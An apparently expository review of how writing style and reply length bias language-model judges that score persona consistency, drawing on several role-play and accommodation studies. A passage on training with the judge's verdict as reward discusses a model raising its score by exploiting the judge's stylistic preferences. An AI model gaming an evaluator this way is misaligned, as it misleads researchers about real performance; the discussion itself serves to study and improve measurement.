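# Effects of writing style and response length on persona-consistency scores from language-model judges

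## What a persona-consistency score measures and how style can affect it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users and researchers often instruct one to adopt a persona, meaning the character, traits, background and manner it should keep, such as those of a vampire from a novel, a patient with depression or a Socratic tutor. Without such an instruction, a model still has a persona of sorts, its default character as a helpful assistant. Researchers usually use a second language model, the judge, to measure how well a model keeps its persona over a long conversation, because reading tens of thousands of lines by hand is slow and expensive. The judge receives a reply or a whole dialogue, along with a rubric that sets out the criteria and the scale, and returns a rating called a persona-consistency score. When the score falls as a conversation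 goes on, researchers usually call this persona drift.

A persona-consistency score may fall because the model is losing its character or because only its writing style has changed. People adjust how they write to suit their readers, and language models do something similar. A model that began in long, formal sentences may end up answering a chatty partner in short, casual ones while its facts, opinions and values stay the same. If the judge gives such a reply a lower rating, the drop reflects only the change in style. The size of this effect matters for every study that uses a judge's ratings to measure drift.

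### From a persona to a falling score

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. Each character was described in the system message, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation starts. The dialogues ran for more than 100 rounds. Some consisted of interview questions about the character's life, and others of ordinary requests from real users, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. A judge model rated every reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style, and on staying in character. All three ratings fell over the rounds, and they fell further in the dialogues made up of ordinary requests.

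Luz de Araujo and colleagues interpret the decline as a return to default assistant behaviour, and some of their evidence does not depend on the judge. Over the rounds, word patterns typical of the characters became rarer, while patterns typical of the same model without a persona became more common. But these patterns include both word choices, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston, and outright departures from the role, such as the baseline's "As an AI". The counts therefore mix style with character, as the judge's ratings may.

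Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a yes-or-no judge instead. Their models played patients, students and chat partners. For each line, without seeing the rest of the conversation, the judge decided whether it contradicted the speaker's background. The score of a dialogue is the share of lines that pass:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

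Here $P$ is the persona prompt, $r_t$ is the reply at turn $t$, $T$ is the number of replies, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the reply consistent with the prompt and 0 otherwise. In one dialogue, a simulated man named Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin according to his description, says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge finds two of his five replies inconsistent, so the score is 0.6.

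Both of these scores compare a reply with the persona description. "Drift" can also mean a move away from how the model began. Abdulhai and colleagues also score whether a line conflicts with the speaker's own earlier lines. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, had a judge check, among other things, whether the voice, tone and register (roughly, the level of formality) of the early turns last through the dialogue. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift without any rating. Before each turn, the same model answers a fixed set of questions about its persona in a separate call, and drift is the distance between those answers and the ones it gave at the start. The distance is computed on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the argument for the measure assumes that paraphrasing barely changes them. If paraphrasing does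 change them, a model that gives the same answer more casually will appear to have drifted. Under any definition based on comparison with the opening turns, a switch of register can count as drift even if the persona description never mentions register.

### The same answer in another manner

Linguists call a speaker's shift toward a partner's way of speaking or writing accommodation, convergence or entrainment. Surface style covers formality, word choice, sentence form and layout, but not what the text asserts. Length needs separate treatment because both casual and formal replies can be long or short, and a judge's score may depend on style but not length, or the reverse.

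Ines, an invented persona, is 61, has kept bees for thirty years, sells honey at a market, and believes that keepers harm their hives by interfering. Early in a conversation, her conversation partner asks in careful prose whether to look inside a hive in January. She answers: "I would advise against opening the hive in January. The bees cluster together to keep warm, and every inspection costs them heat, which they can replace only by eating their stores. In thirty years of keeping bees I have lost more colonies to my own curiosity than to frost." By turn 40, the partner is typing in lower case and asks again. She writes: "nah, not in jan. they're huddled for warmth, every peek costs heat and they burn stores to get it back. 30 yrs in, lost more hives to being nosy than to frost."

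The rewrite shortens the answer from 49 words to 32 and replaces full sentences with fragments. It keeps the advice, the reason for it, the mention of thirty years and the rueful admission. But "nah" sounds slightly firmer than "I would advise against", and a demanding reader could call that a change of attitude. Changing only the style is hard, so any test that relies on such rewrites has to check whether they changed anything else.

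Real dialogues are often less clear-cut. Abdulhai and colleagues print a conversation between Deborah, a community liaison from Fayetteville, West Virginia, and Emilia, an artistic type from around Duluth. Emilia reuses Deborah's opening, "As a community liaison, I find solace", in a sentence about parks in the Duluth area. Deborah then repeats Emilia's sentence word for word, which places her in a city unconnected to her background. The judge rightly rejects the last three of her five lines. Deborah's convergence with Emilia went as far as copying, and she took on a false fact along with the phrasing. A model's tendency to match its partner can therefore damage the persona itself, so not every drop in score that accompanies accommodation should be treated as an artefact of the judge.

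### When the lower score is right

Suppose the judge gives Ines's formal answer a 5 and her casual one a 4. Whether the difference is a mistake depends on her description.

If the persona specification includes the line "writes in full, courteous sentences", the casual answer breaks it and the lower score is correct, even if what the answer says about beekeeping is sound. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, write personas that consist almost entirely of style instructions like this one. Their models play customers who talk to customer-service agents, and each persona sets a level (none, low, medium or high) for eight features, including hedging, politeness markers, question rate and message length. Because the persona specifies length, a customer who grows terse to match a terse agent has failed to follow it, and simple counts can show this without a judge.

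If the description covers only Ines's age, trade and opinions, it doesn't favour either style, and the lower score is an error. One could object that every persona implies a style, and Konnelly and colleagues come close to saying so. They adopt the sociolinguistic view that a persona is a social type built up through recurrent choices of language, with no character behind the words. But one of their own examples, a speaker who takes on a "gay diva" persona among close friends, suggests that the same person uses different styles in different company. Persona prompts usually describe a whole person, who may well write one way to a stranger and another way forty messages later. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly concede that their own scores treat identity as static and may penalise justified shifts in tone.

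Descriptions are hard to judge against when they imply a manner of speaking without stating it. A shy person probably writes briefly and hedges, though perhaps not with an old friend. A courtroom judge speaks formally from the bench but may speak casually over lunch. Two careful raters could disagree about whether a casual reply fits either person, and the description would not tell them who was right. *Back in Style* gives an anxious customer's persona in more than one form. The version built from adjectives and sample phrases sets formality to "High" and words its questions as complete sentences, while a sample message elsewhere in the paper, from the same anxious type, opens with "umm" and adds a sad emoticon. Both are recognisably anxious despite the difference in style. The rate-based version also has a setting called "convergence_tendency", at 7. If that means what its name suggests,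 matching the partner's style is part of this customer's character, and a judge would be wrong to penalise it.

Models also do not reliably give each persona a distinct writing style. Konnelly and colleagues tested whether a statistical profile of spelling and function words could tell their personas apart, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. In text conversations, the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 0.45 and 0.57 with adjective-based descriptions and between 0.59 and 0.67 with explicit feature levels. The Gemini and Gemma models stayed below 0.5 with both. Labels such as "anxious" or "methodical" thus produced little distinct style, so a judge that scores responses against an expected style is applying its own assumptions about how such people write.

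One persona can also fall under different cases for different features. Under the prompt in *Persistent Personas?*, responses should reflect the character's "experiences, beliefs, and vocabulary", so losing the vocabulary is a real failure. But the prompt sets no length, and for most of these characters it is unclear whether they would answer in two sentences or ten.

### Shift times sensitivity

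Write $f(c, x)$ for the score a judge gives to a reply with content $c$ and style $x$, where $x$ runs from 0 (formal) to 10 (casual). Between an early reply $(c_0, x_0)$ and a late one $(c_1, x_1)$ the score changes by

$$[f(c_1,x_1) - f(c_1,x_0)] + [f(c_1,x_0) - f(c_0,x_0)]$$

The left bracket compares the late reply with a hypothetical version that has the same content in the early style. This is the part of the change due to style. The right bracket is the part due to content. So far this is only bookkeeping. For modest shifts, though, the style part is roughly

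$$(x_1 - x_0) \times k$$

where $k$ is the judge's sensitivity, in points of score per unit of style. Length gets a product of its own. With invented numbers: over many replies Ines moves 4 units toward casual, each unit costs a tenth of a point, and her average score drops from 4.6 to 4.0. Style then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6. If she also writes 17 fewer words per reply and each missing word costs 0.006, length takes another 0.1, and only 0.1 remains for content.

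The product is small if either factor is small. If models rarely pick up slang from their partners, a judge that penalizes slang heavily will still have little effect on their scores. Scores also won't drop if the judge ignores register, however much the models adapt to their partners' style.

The linear formula fails in some predictable cases. Judges return whole numbers, or a bare yes or no, so a small shift in style may leave the score unchanged while a slightly larger one lowers it by a full point. In a five-line dialogue with yes-or-no verdicts, one changed verdict moves the score by 0.2. A reply that already has the lowest rating cannot lose more. If a persona has an ideal style, the score peaks at that style. The slope at a peak is zero, so the formula predicts no loss for any shift, although a large shift clearly lowers the score.

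The judge's sensitivity to style is also unlikely to be the same in every setting. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), an emotional style lowered the conscientiousness scores of conscientious personas in ordinary chat, but not when the model played a salesperson or a customer. It is therefore risky to multiply the average style shift from one study by the average sensitivity from another. Suppose half of all dialogues shift by 8 units and lose 0.1 points per unit, while the other half do not shift and would lose no points if they did. The true average loss is 0.4 points, but multiplying the average shift of 4 units by the average sensitivity of 0.05 points per unit gives 0.2.

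### Confounder or mediator

Whether researchers should hold style constant and measure the remaining decline depends on what they want to know.

If Ines's score falls over forty turns with a casual partner, whether to hold her style constant depends on the research question. One researcher might ask how such a conversation affects the score. The partner makes Ines's replies more casual, which lowers the score, so style is a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces part of its effect. Holding it constant would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Another researcher might ask whether the score fell because Ines is giving up her convictions. A casual partner might coax her out of them, for example by joking that bees are tougher than she thinks, but would also lower the score separately by making her style more casual. The partner's casualness is then a confounder,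 because it influences both the supposed cause (lost convictions) and the outcome (the score) and so distorts their apparent relation. Holding style constant removes the separate effect of style, as this researcher wants.

Even then, correcting for style can remove evidence of a real change in character. For example, Ines may write carelessly because she has stopped caring about bees.

Statistics alone cannot distinguish these situations. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), language models chose remedies for complaints rewritten in several styles. Within a complaint, style explained at most 2.3% of the variation in any content measure. In the statistical breakdown of the models' decisions, irrelevant delivery outweighed relevant content by a factor of roughly four to seven. By the paper's own account, however, the breakdown does not identify causal mediators, and the measured attributes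 correlate with one another and come from a model's scoring of the finished rewrites.

A direct test would change only the style or length of persona replies and show both versions to the same judge. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this. The existing evidence addresses only one part of the effect at a time. Rubrics list the features a judge is told to weigh, and studies of accommodation measure the size of the style shift. Evidence on sensitivity to such shifts comes from tests that rewrite other kinds of answers and from experiments that vary speaking style before a personality assessment. Comparisons of persona scores with reply length, word counts and human ratings provide some partial checks.

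## What the scoring instructions tell judges to look at

A published judge prompt shows which features its designers wanted the score to reflect, including whether they would accept a lower score for a change of tone alone. Most prompts don't mention length. A prompt shows only what its designers intended, because the judge may not follow its instructions correctly.

### Knowledge, style and staying in character

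Luz de Araujo and colleagues used an open-weight model, Atla Selene Mini, as the judge and had it rate each reply on one criterion at a time. They gave it the user's message, the reply and a rubric, and instructed it to base the score on the rubric alone.

| Score | What the judge rates | Style | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fit with the character's background facts and knowledge | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but omissions can cost points |
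| Style | How well the reply reflects personality and values "in content, tone, and interactional style" | Named, together with content | Not mentioned |
| Staying in character | Absence of references to being a language model or to the prompt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both of Ines's answers about the hive should get the same score under the knowledge rubric, because they contain the same facts. Length could still affect the score, because a 3 covers "inconsistencies or omissions". A shorter answer that left out her thirty years of experience might lose a point even if it contradicted nothing.

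Luz de Araujo and colleagues define the style score in their paper as faithfulness to the character's conversational style. But the rubric they gave the judge reserves the lowest score for replies that don't fit the character's "personality and values", and the highest for replies that reflect both in all aspects. A model playing Gaston should lose points if it turns modest but keeps his exclamation marks, or if it boasts in flat prose, and the score doesn't show which happened. The rating therefore doesn't measure surface style alone, and subtracting it from the others would also subtract some of the character.

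Most of the eight character descriptions suggest how the character speaks without specifying it. Juno MacGuff is known for "quick comebacks", which suggests short replies, and three characters have a catchphrase. The printed judge template has no separate slot for the description. If the user's message didn't include it either, the judge had to rely on information from its training about these famous characters, including how they talk.

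In the interviews, the ratings were significantly below those of the opening round only near the end. In the dialogues made up of ordinary requests, they were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered, and by round 14 they were also significantly below the interview ratings. The models had not run out of room for the conversation, since the longest dialogue took up 110,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads), less than half of what that model can process at once. The gap between the two kinds of dialogue also remained when the team plotted the ratings against total tokens instead of rounds. This controls for the length of the whole dialogue, but individual replies may still have become longer or shorter.

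If the judge followed the wording, the drop in staying in character reflects real lapses. Some of the ordinary requests, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", could easily prompt them. The team ran each dialogue with the questions in two shuffled orders, so such questions are unlikely to have been clustered at the end. But the judge may not have followed the wording. Models with no persona had poor fidelity ratings in every round, yet an answer such as a plain shortbread recipe contains no reference to being an AI. Perhaps the judge also penalised the missing voice, which the top score's phrase "fully consistent with the role" would allow. We can't tell from the averages, because other answers from the same models presumably did mention being an AI.

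The fall in the style rating is harder to interpret. A recipe request gives Gaston little occasion to boast and leads the model toward numbered steps, so both his character and his voice may fade. A change in the users' style was probably not the main cause, because their messages came from fixed lists and did not gradually become more casual. The replies could have moved toward the users' general register, but they could equally have moved toward the model's own default style, as the word patterns suggest.

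### Instructions to ignore length

In another part of the study, the judge compared two answers to a question about the character's life or expertise, one from the model and one from an existing dataset. Here Luz de Araujo and colleagues did tell the judge not to let length affect its choice, and not to automatically prefer longer or more emotional answers. A concise answer could win if it was truer to the character.

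The same prompt also included an instruction to consider the "level of detail", and richness and detail could count in an answer's favour under the rubric. More detail usually makes an answer longer, so a judge that follows both instructions has to reward the added content while ignoring the added length, and it may not be able to.

The model won a significantly smaller share of comparisons after every tested amount of prior dialogue than with none. The questions were the same each time, so harder questions can't explain the drop. Unlike the ratings of individual dialogue replies, this measure showed no significant difference between interviews and ordinary requests. The two measures differ in the instruction about length, but also in their questions, rubrics and use of a reference answer. Isolating the instruction's effect would require running the same comparisons with and without it.

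Style and length can also affect personality ratings. The team interviewed the models with open-ended questions and had the judge score the answers on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. For conscientiousness, the scale runs from "Strongly unstructured" to "Strongly organized". These labels can describe a page of text as well as a person, so an answer with headings and numbered steps looks organised whoever is speaking. The extraversion rubric refers to the "quantity and intensity of interpersonal interaction", which a judge could easily take as a reason to rate a talkative answer higher than a terse one. Neither rubric warns against this. Over the dialogues, the models' trait profiles moved toward the profiles they had without a persona. A return to the default assistant's layout could produce part of that movement even if the attitudes in the answers stayed the same.

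### Contradictions with the description

Abdulhai and colleagues based their scores on contradiction, which gives style less influence. One score, prompt-to-line consistency, is a yes-or-no check of a line against the persona description. The judge first states the intention behind the line, and the speaker fails if either the line or the intention contradicts the description. The judge's prompt doesn't mention style or length, and its focus on intention draws attention away from wording, so both of Ines's answers should pass.

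Wording matters when the description is about behaviour. Casey, a simulated 19-year-old student with social anxiety, apologises often and constantly has second thoughts. The judge passed one of Casey's lines partly because of the phrases "I think maybe" and "But now that I'm thinking about it". A confident rewrite of the same thought would remove this evidence, and a judge could reasonably reject it because Casey's description nearly requires such hedges. Even a prompt about intentions and contradictions can therefore lead a judge to rely on small features of phrasing.

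Some of the printed verdicts also contradict the judge's own reasoning. In one teaching dialogue, the student should connect ideas from different subjects. The judge's explanations describe all five of the student's replies as doing this, but three end in "YES", the answer that the prompt assigns to a contradiction, so the dialogue scores 0.4. In another, the student should propose real-world case studies but mostly comments on Napoleon's charisma. Three of the judge's explanations state that the reply contradicts the student's background, but the dialogue scores a perfect 1.0. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the first shows that a mix-up over the answer format can lower a dialogue's score by 0.6, whatever the student's style.

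A contradiction rule also makes length matter in a way that its designers may not have intended. Suppose each factual claim in a reply has a 5% chance of conflicting with the description, independently of the others. A reply with $n$ claims then passes with probability

$$0.95^n$$

Whether longer replies score higher or lower depends partly on whether the rubric tells judges to look for errors or for signs of personality. Suppose a reply passes only if every claim fits the persona, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of fitting. A reply with two claims would then pass about 90% of the time, and one with eight about 66%. Longer replies would score lower even if the speaker was no less faithful on any single point. A rubric that rewards signs of personality could have the opposite effect, since a longer reply has more room for them.

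Abdulhai and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-8B wrote more varied dialogue than Mistral-7B but had lower consistency scores, which they describe as a possible trade-off between richness and stability. One simulated speaker, Anaís, received a perfect score for five lines that mostly repeat her wish to connect people through food. Lines this vague contain little that a judge could mark as a contradiction. Length varied less than it might have because, in the chat and teaching dialogues, the researchers repeatedly reminded the models to keep each statement under two sentences.

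### Contradictions with earlier lines

Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with the speaker's previous ones:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because the score is a minimum, a reply gets 0 if it conflicts with even one of the speaker's earlier lines, and 1 otherwise. The judge receives the conversation but not the persona description, and it should report only a "CLEAR conflict or inconsistency".

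Line-to-line consistency can stay high when a speaker has left the persona completely. Ethan's stories about rescues agree with his first reply, in which he claimed to be a rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest, and the judge for this score can't detect that the claim was false. In open-ended chat, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.619 on prompt-to-line consistency and 0.992 on line-to-line consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues found that as conversations grew longer, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell for Llama and Mistral while line-to-line consistency rose. They explain that lines inconsistent with the prompt generally agree with each other.

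Given the formula, this can't be the whole explanation. If Ethan had mentioned Wisconsin early on, every later claim to come from the Pacific Northwest would conflict with that line and count as 0. The score stays high only if the speaker never stated the true fact or if the judge overlooks the conflict, which is easier to do as the history grows. The score also wasn't high in every setting, and the same Llama model averaged only 0.681 when it played therapy patients. In the paper's breakdown by dialogue length, Llama's prompt-to-line consistency fell in therapy from 0.738 for 10-line dialogues to 0.571 for 60-line ones, but rose in open-ended chat from 0.488 to 0.714.

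The prompt leaves open whether a change of register counts as an inconsistency. If it does, then under the strict rule, once Ines had switched to casual writing, every later casual reply would conflict with her formal opening and score 0. Average scores were above 0.9 in most of the tested combinations of model and task, which suggests that the judge rarely penalised such changes or that the models rarely made them.

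### Multiple-choice answers

Question-answer consistency does more to take writing style out of the reply. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the persona description, each with five options and a correct answer. During the dialogue, the simulated speaker answers them, and the judge checks the answers:

$$C_{\text{QA}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

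Here $K$ is the number of questions, $a_k$ is the correct answer to question $k$, and $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the answer given at turn $t$. A chosen option carries almost no tone, and a chatty explanation around it shouldn't affect a judge that only compares the choice with the correct answer.

However, the score may miss contradictions in the conversation. The speaker can see its description when it answers, so a patient could correctly choose "avoids crowds" and then talk happily about a festival in the next line. If the description requires a certain way of speaking, the score can also miss a failure to use it. A high score alongside a falling dialogue rating therefore doesn't prove that the rating fell because of style, because the model may still answer questions about the persona correctly while no longer acting on those facts in the dialogue.

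### Training a model on the judge's verdict

A judge's sensitivity to style matters more when researchers use its verdicts to train a model. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. They used the prompt-to-line verdict as the reward, and the same judge model scored the trained speakers afterwards.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of a patient's faithful lines when they are in full sentences but only 70% when they are in fragments. A model that writes half its lines each way scores 80%. If training teaches it to write only full sentences, its score rises to 90%, although the patient's symptoms and beliefs are the same. Training rewards this gain just as it would reward a real improvement in how the model plays the patient.

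Reinforcement learning could have raised the model's score by exploiting the judge's preferences when it played therapy patients, but not by much in open-ended chat. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate existing dialogues, without using the judge's verdicts as a reward. In open-ended chat, imitation raised the score from 0.619 to 0.980, and reinforcement learning added only 0.001. For therapy patients, imitation lowered the score from 0.657 to 0.561, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.904. That gain of 0.343 depended on the judge's verdicts, and the descriptions in this task are the ones that most often concern how a person talks.

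Some or all of the gain may be real. Simulated patients often recover implausibly fast, and a model that avoids this is more faithful to its description. The paper also reports that human ratings of a small sample supported the improvement. On a separate benchmark of ordinary requests, the trained model's answers were only about 3% longer than the original model's, so training did not make it much wordier in general. A second judge rated the trained patients' adaptivity at just 40%, which might mean they were rigid speakers, but without the same rating for the untrained patients, we can't tell whether training caused this. Comparing the patients' hedging, sentence length and formality before and after training would have given a clearer answer.

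### Separate criteria for voice and character

Researchers can also score voice separately. In *PersonaGym*, Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 200 personas and had two judge models score the replies from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Linguistic Habits covers jargon, syntax, tone and speech style. Persona Consistency covers whether the model sticks to the persona's attributes when asked about them directly. The other three cover the persona's actions, its reasons for them, and toxic language.

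All ten models scored lower on Linguistic Habits than on Persona Consistency. The gap ranged from 0.35 points for Llama-2-13B to 1.07 for GPT-3.5, which averaged 3.63 on Linguistic Habits and 4.70 on Persona Consistency. The judges evidently didn't give the same score for everything, but the gap doesn't show that a judge can separate voice from character within a single reply. Samuel and colleagues used different questions for each criterion, and the questions about speech may have been harder to answer well.

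*A Thousand Words or An Image* (2025), a study of personas presented as text or as pictures, defines two criteria with the same names. Persona Consistency requires strict adherence to the description and no attributes beyond it. This could again penalise length, because longer replies have more room for additions. For example, Ines's remark that she has lost colonies through her curiosity has no basis in her description. Linguistic Habits rewards idioms, colloquialisms, jargon and the absence of generic phrasing. By that standard, Ines's casual answer could score higher than her formal one, so a shift in style need not lower a persona score and may raise it if the rubric favours a distinctive voice.

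Even if a rubric doesn't mention length, its examples can lead judges to consider it. For every question, Samuel and colleagues had a model write a sample reply for each possible score, tailored to the persona, and showed these samples to the judges. If the 5-point sample is two folksy sentences long, a judge may mark down a faithful answer that is longer or plainer. In the paper's opening illustration, a cowboy begins both of his answers with "Well, partner". His description is just "a cowboy", so the model filled in the voice from a stereotype, and a model that writes the samples may do the same.

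Researchers lose much of the benefit of separate criteria when they average them. With five equally weighted criteria, a one-point drop in Linguistic Habits lowers the overall score by only 0.2. In *PersonaGym*, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-8B both have an overall score of 4.49, but GPT-4.1 scores higher on Linguistic Habits and Llama-3-8B on Persona Consistency. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five-part average for its main comparison, in which immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower than moral ones in all five models tested. But one of the five criteria gives higher scores to less toxic replies, so a convincing portrayal of a villain could lower the score. Readers need the breakdown by criterion, which is in the paper's appendix, to see how much this contributes to the gap.

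The judge prompt in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) combines the features earlier, by listing linguistic style among three things to consider before giving a single score. *Beyond Recall* (2026), which takes almost the opposite approach, describes PersonaGym as a test of "surface-presentation consistency", though this understates PersonaGym's criteria for actions and reasons. The rubric in *Beyond Recall* scores predictions of how a person will respond in new situations, and a reply that captures the voice but gets the response wrong receives 2 out of 5. This rule prevents a model from earning a high score through voice alone, but it doesn't settle how a judge should treat a correct response in the wrong voice, which is the situation when only style has drifted.

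All of these rubrics compare replies with a fixed description. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead lets characters in a simulated story develop, so any part of a character's profile can change with enough evidence. Mood may change quickly, while personality changes only after repeated signs. If a judge scored Ines against such a profile, her casual writing could count as a development once the profile included it. That would avoid penalising justified change, but it could hide drift, because a profile that keeps adjusting to the model's behaviour will always seem to fit.

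Separate criteria therefore help most when researchers report each score and the description makes clear what the voice should be. A warranted deduction for voice then stays out of the score for facts. Separate criteria can't make up for a missing description of the voice or stop a judge's impression on one criterion from influencing another. A judge that marks Ines down for saying "nah" may also lower her knowledge score because the word makes her sound less knowledgeable.

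## How far models take on a partner's style and length

The effect of style on a persona score depends partly on how much models adapt to their partners' writing. Similar wording alone doesn't prove adaptation. If Ines and her partner both write "hive" and "frost", they are probably just discussing the same subject. If her sentences get shorter in every long conversation, whoever she is talking to, the partner isn't the cause. To isolate adaptation, researchers need to know how she would have written to someone else on the same subject and at the same point in the conversation. None of the studies below controls for all of this.

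### Personality and style in the same agents

In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) made an early attempt to measure both personality consistency and adaptation. They gave GPT-3.5 one of two personas. The "creative" agents were extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" agents were the opposite. Each agent answered a Big Five questionnaire, wrote a personal story and answered the questionnaire again. In a second condition, the agent wrote its story after reading one by an agent of the other type.

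The agents' language became much more alike after they read another agent's story. A simple classifier using counts of word categories, such as pronouns and positive emotions, identified the writer's persona in 98.5% of the stories written alone, but in only 66% of those written after the reading. Guessing between the two personas would be right about half the time. The creative agents adapted more than the analytical ones.

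On the questionnaire, creative agents answered consistently whether they wrote a story alone or read a partner's story first. Analytical agents moved toward the creative profile on all five traits after writing alone, and moved less when they had first read a creative agent's story, so the partner can't explain the change. The agents that adapted their language most did not lose the most consistency, although we would expect them to if one change caused the other.

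This also doesn't rule out an effect of style on persona scores, because the agents rated themselves and no judge read their stories. The word counts also mix style with content, since a story written in response to a sad one may contain sad words only because of its plot.

### Replacing one speaker in a human dialogue

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared models with people at the same point in a conversation. They took dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written for English learners. A model read the first five turns, then replaced the speaker of the sixth turn for the rest of the dialogue. The other speaker's lines stayed the same.

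This substitution design lets researchers compare the model's line with a random line from the same collection and with the line the human actually wrote at that point. The random line shows how much any two lines resemble each other. Since the human was responding to the same message, a model that resembles the partner more than the human did is probably doing more than staying on topic, although it may also be sticking to the topic more closely.

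Blevins and colleagues tested eight models from the Llama and Gemma families, each in a pretrained version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests. In DailyDialog, about 24% of the words in human replies also appeared in the partner's last message. The pretrained models reused 31% to 34%, or roughly one more word than a person in a ten-word reply. The three larger instruction-tuned Gemma models reused about as much as people did. In the radio interviews, seven of the eight instruction-tuned models reused less than people did.

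In DailyDialog and the films, instruction-tuned models repeated their partner's proper nouns far more often than people did, but in the interviews the Gemma models repeated them less often than people did. For function words (small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions), the instruction-tuned models were on average close to the human level in DailyDialog. No single degree of accommodation therefore describes a model's whole style.

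A model can also get a high similarity score without adapting to its partner. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some", than people did, whether or not the partner had just used one. Since most messages in DailyDialog contain no quantifier, a model that rarely uses them will usually match its partner.

Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. People's replies resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's. The models' replies showed the same pattern on most measures, so the models were also picking up the style of the speaker they replaced. Ines's earlier replies might similarly help keep her style stable, but once she has written several casual ones, they could just as easily keep her casual.

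### Matching the partner's length

For length, Blevins and colleagues used a score that equals 1 when the two messages are equally long:

$$S = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the length of the reply and $b$ is the length of the partner's last message. The average turn in DailyDialog is about 13 words long. The table shows, for some of the average scores, how long a single reply to a 13-word message would have to be to earn that score.

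| Source of the reply | Average length score | Equivalent reply length |
|---|---|---|
| Original human speaker | 0.691 | 6.9 or 24.6 words |
| Random line | 0.663 | 6.5 or 26.2 words |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.733 | 7.5 or 22.5 words |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.718 | 7.3 or 23.2 words |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 5.7 or 29.6 words |

The differences are small. For replies shorter than the partner's message, the human and random scores are less than half a word apart. The largest Gemma model matched its partner's length less closely than a random line did. It also scored below the random line in the films, while the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored above the human speakers there.

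The evidence on length matching is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Blevins and colleagues report that models matched length significantly better than people in 30 of 48 cases (62.5%). But for all 16 model versions, the printed length scores for the radio interviews are identical to those for the films to five decimal places. One column is presumably a copying error. All 16 interview scores are well above the human score, so if the summary used the printed scores, those 16 could account for more than half of the 30 cases.

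The researchers also cut replies off at 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, which hides how long a chat model would have continued. The cutoff could make a wordy model seem better at matching short messages than it is. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a persona that usually writes 200 words would drop to 50 for a terse partner.

### Copying more or writing more

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) reanalysed the DailyDialog replies to measure how often they repeated the partner's grammatical patterns. A pattern is a rule for building a phrase, such as an article followed by a noun ("the hive"). Instruction-tuned models repeated 19% to 26% of the patterns in the partner's last message, compared with 14% to 17% for the pretrained versions. All eight instruction-tuned models also repeated more of their partners' patterns than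 the original human speakers did.

Much of this overlap depends on how many grammatical patterns the replies contain. Suppose the partner's message has ten patterns. Ines could give a brief reply with four patterns, two of them shared with the message, or a fuller reply with ten patterns, five of them shared. The fuller reply has more total overlap because it repeats half of the partner's patterns, while the brief one repeats a fifth. But half of the patterns in each reply are shared. Eberstadt uses "conditional reuse" for the tendency to repeat a partner's patterns when comparing replies with the same number of patterns. Ines would show more conditional reuse if the four-pattern reply shared three patterns with the message instead of two.

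When Eberstadt held the number of patterns constant, instruction-tuned models reused patterns less than pretrained ones, rather than more. Only three of the eight instruction-tuned models showed no more conditional reuse than humans, although the paper's title says this of instruction-tuned models generally. For the other five, the odds of reuse were about 1.2 to 1.7 times the human odds, compared with 2 to 2.5 times for the pretrained models.

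A model that writes full sentences to everyone will appear to accommodate a partner who writes full sentences, even though its style hasn't changed. Eberstadt therefore also compared each reply with an unrelated message. For instruction-tuned models, the odds that a pattern reappeared in the reply were two to three times higher when it came from the actual partner's message. Eberstadt acknowledges that some of this difference may still be due to topic, because a question about prices and its answer tend to need similar phrases.

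### Conversations with real users

In the substitution experiments, the partner couldn't react to the model. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, instead studied real conversations between users and ChatGPT from a collection called WildChat, in eight languages. The measure compares how often a speaker uses a feature after the partner has just used it with how often the speaker uses it overall:

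$$P(\text{reply has feature} \mid \text{message has feature}) - P(\text{reply has feature})$$

In English, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely to use a common noun when the user had just used it. Users were 14 points more likely to use a noun that ChatGPT had just used, close to the 10 to 13 points for people talking to each other in two other collections. For function words, the increase averaged 7 points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for users. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users in the other seven languages.

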